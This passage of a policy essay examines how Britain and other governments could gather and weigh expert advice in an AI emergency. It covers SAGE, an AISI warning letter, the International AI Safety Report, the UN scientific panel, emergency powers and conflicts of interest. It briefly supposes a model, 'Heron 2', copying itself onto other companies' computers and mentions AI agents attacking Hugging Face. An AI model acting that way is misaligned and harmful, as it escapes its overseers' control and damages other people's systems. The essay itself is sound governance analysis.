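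The government also launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in July 2026 under Lord Vallance, who co-chaired SAGE during the pandemic as Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Despite this link, the taskforce sounds much more like a delivery body than an emergency advisory group. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presents it as a way to put AI at the centre of government.

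In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, giving the government an obvious occasion to use its emergency arrangements. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review of the lessons and a review of cyber defences across government. Downing Street's account does not mention SAGE. If SAGE was not convened, that may have been sensible, since finding the attackers is mainly a job for the security services and, according to LBC, payments were continuing.

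The letter is a better reason to convene SAGE, because it describes the kind of growing risk that a "precautionary SAGE" is meant for. AISI could present its evidence, the developers could answer questions, and experts independent of both could say where they agreed. This would need no new law, and the Cabinet Committee would receive the result.

President Trump has instead asked a standing body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a report on the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. A council can take a broad view, but unless it can see confidential test results, its report will depend on what developers and officials choose to share.

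### Two slower models

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to give governments a shared account of the science. The 30 countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit agreed to support it. DSIT told Parliament that Britain had commissioned it and that the AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel that governments and international organisations nominated.

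Governments can comment on the International AI Safety Report but can't veto its text, because the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers have the final say. Governments do, by contrast, approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. That process is slower and gives them more chance to remove awkward findings, but it also makes the result harder for them to disown.

The report handles dissent by describing disagreements in the text. On loss of control, for example, the 2025 edition recorded that some experts considered it implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister can learn the range of opinion from this, but not how many experts hold each view or whether those who disagree have seen different evidence.

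An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report, the team added two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one mainly on safeguards. Developers can still release a new model before the next update.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, over American objections. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel produces a yearly summary report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

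| | AISI's letter | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Two directors of one institute | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 appointed experts |
| Role of governments | One government employs the authors | They nominate advisers, who can comment | They appoint the members together |
| Dissent | No separate record | Described in the text, usually without numbers | No fixed right to a minority statement appears in the resolution |
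| Speed | Public within a day | Yearly, with occasional updates | Yearly, with progress updates |

The UN panel's rules on nationality and affiliation are an advantage because they prevent any single government or company from filling it with its own people. But the panel's task under the resolution is to synthesise existing research, which limits its use in a dispute. If AISI and OpenAI disagreed about an unreleased model, the panel would have no research on the model to synthesise until someone published some.

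Neither body would be much use in the first week of an emergency, though both could save time. An emergency group that starts from an agreed summary of the science can spend its first meeting on what is new. If Heron 2 began copying itself to other companies' computers, for example, the experts could start by examining the logs instead of debating whether models can do this in principle.

### Proposals for AI emergencies

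In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the government needs emergency powers over AI. Its proposals included powers to make developers share information and to restrict public access to a model.

Suppose attackers shut down a water company, and AISI suspects that they used Heron 2, but the developer denies it. The government could get the relevant logs within hours, instead of negotiating for them, if it had the power to demand information. If it also had the power to restrict access, it could suspend the model while experts read the logs. Restricting access is more dangerous, because hospitals or banks may depend on Heron 2, and the attackers may have used a different model. A short suspension that expires unless ministers publish their reasons would limit the damage from a mistake.

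Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and if existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. These powers could be used for an attack on the water supply, but the AISI letter's "highly uncertain" evidence about a gradual process is a weak basis for claiming that an emergency is about to occur.

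The British government also has limited power over an American company. A minister could order the company to stop serving British customers, but might struggle to get records from its servers in California, especially if the US government objected. Britain's temporary loss of early access to models in September 2026 shows this is a realistic concern.

China's general emergency framework can accommodate AI, and its 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI risks. The country's emergency response law, revised in 2024, covers prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. For Heron 2, these four phases would mean testing the model before release, watching for misuse, restricting it during an attack, and finding out afterwards what went wrong.

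The phases are a useful checklist because they cover the work before an emergency as fully as the response. They are less useful as a timetable, because a developer may be recovering from an incident with Heron while monitoring Heron 2 and testing Heron 3, and the evidence from all three may be relevant to the same dispute. China's system also gives the authorities wide powers to direct companies. That makes a fast decision easier, but outsiders have little chance of learning whether the experts disagreed.

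In capability-based planning, planners ask what they would need in many different emergencies instead of trying to predict which one will happen. "Capability" here means something a government can do, rather than something a model can do. Planners might need a telephone number that a developer answers at night, a team that can repeat a test within two days, or a way to warn hospitals without relying on the internet. They then hold exercises to see whether these work.

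This reduces the risk of preparing for influenza and then facing a coronavirus. But there is always another capability to buy, and this approach doesn't give planners a stopping point. They still need a few scenarios to decide how much of each capability they want.

Parts of Britain's response already look like this, and they don't depend on knowing which model attackers will use next. Downing Street says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services and some other firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The latest Budget also set aside £500 million for testing frontier models, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

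Applied to a dispute about Heron 2, the three approaches would probably divide the work as follows:

| Approach | Who convenes experts | Who supplies evidence | Who rules on a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers in Britain | The Chief Scientific Adviser, through SAGE | The developer, under a legal duty, and AISI | Ministers, subject to the courts |
| China's four phases | The responsible authority | Companies and state laboratories, at the authority's direction | The same authority |
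| Capability-based planning | A person named in the plan | Sources that the plan has tested in exercises | A decision-maker named in the plan |

None of these approaches would make the experts agree. An official can suspend Heron 2 while the experts still disagree, but should not describe that decision as a scientific finding. The experts' separate conclusions belong in the record because the official may have to reconsider a week later.

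### How well does the analogy hold?

Much of the evidence about an AI model exists only on its developer's computers, whereas an epidemic leaves evidence in hospitals all over the country, and anyone with a satellite image could estimate the size of the Gulf oil slick. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face in detail because OpenAI gave it transcripts. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but not the agents' reasoning or their message board.

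BP was in a similar position until it released its video of the leak. Burnham has asked AI companies to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly. A request will often be enough, but it is least reliable when the records would embarrass the company, which is also when experts are most likely to disagree.

Experts without ties to the developer are also hard to find. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI before she joined AISI. Sunak, who created the institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. Matt Clifford remained chair of ARIA, a government research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether any conflict of interest would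 be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

The organisers need to answer her question before an emergency. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would remove many of the people who understand how these models work. A better rule would let them explain the evidence and answer questions, but leave the conclusions to people with no current financial tie to the company involved or its competitors. Former employees may still own shares, so the organisers would have to ask them whether they do.

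This rule requires a long list of candidates. Suppose a group needs six experts, and each person on the list has a 40% chance of being both available and free of such ties. If these chances are independent, a list of 12 people would yield at least six experts only about a third of the time, while a list of 24 would do so 96% of the time. A group that recruits in a hurry through existing networks, as SAGE did in 2020, would probably get the best-connected experts instead.

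An AI emergency may also have no clear start, unlike the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which happened on a known date. Recursive self-improvement might look like a series of good months at an AI company. The reason for the British government's change of mood is itself open to interpretation. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough's view that it took both an event (the attack on the work and pensions department) and a warning about a trend (the AISI letter) to get Burnham "truly exercised".

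A government can choose its triggers in advance, such as a model crossing a developer's highest threshold or a sudden rise in attacks. According to LBC, Burnham said that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports may rise faster than attacks do, because people report more attacks when the news covers them heavily.

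Most alarms will be false if real emergencies are rare. Suppose an emergency begins in 1% of months, and a trigger detects 90% of them but also goes off in 5% of the other months. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real. The first response should therefore be modest, such as a meeting of a few experts the next day, with wider powers available only if they find something. Similar reasoning supports AI minister Kanishka Narayan's advice that people open a second bank account, which costs little and would help in many kinds of outage.

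An AI emergency may be easier to handle than an epidemic in one respect, because a developer can suspend a model that runs only on its own computers. If the institute and the developer disagree about Heron 2, a two-day pause could give both time to run the deciding test. Pausing is no longer an option once somebody has stolen or published the weights, so the experts should first ask who has a copy.
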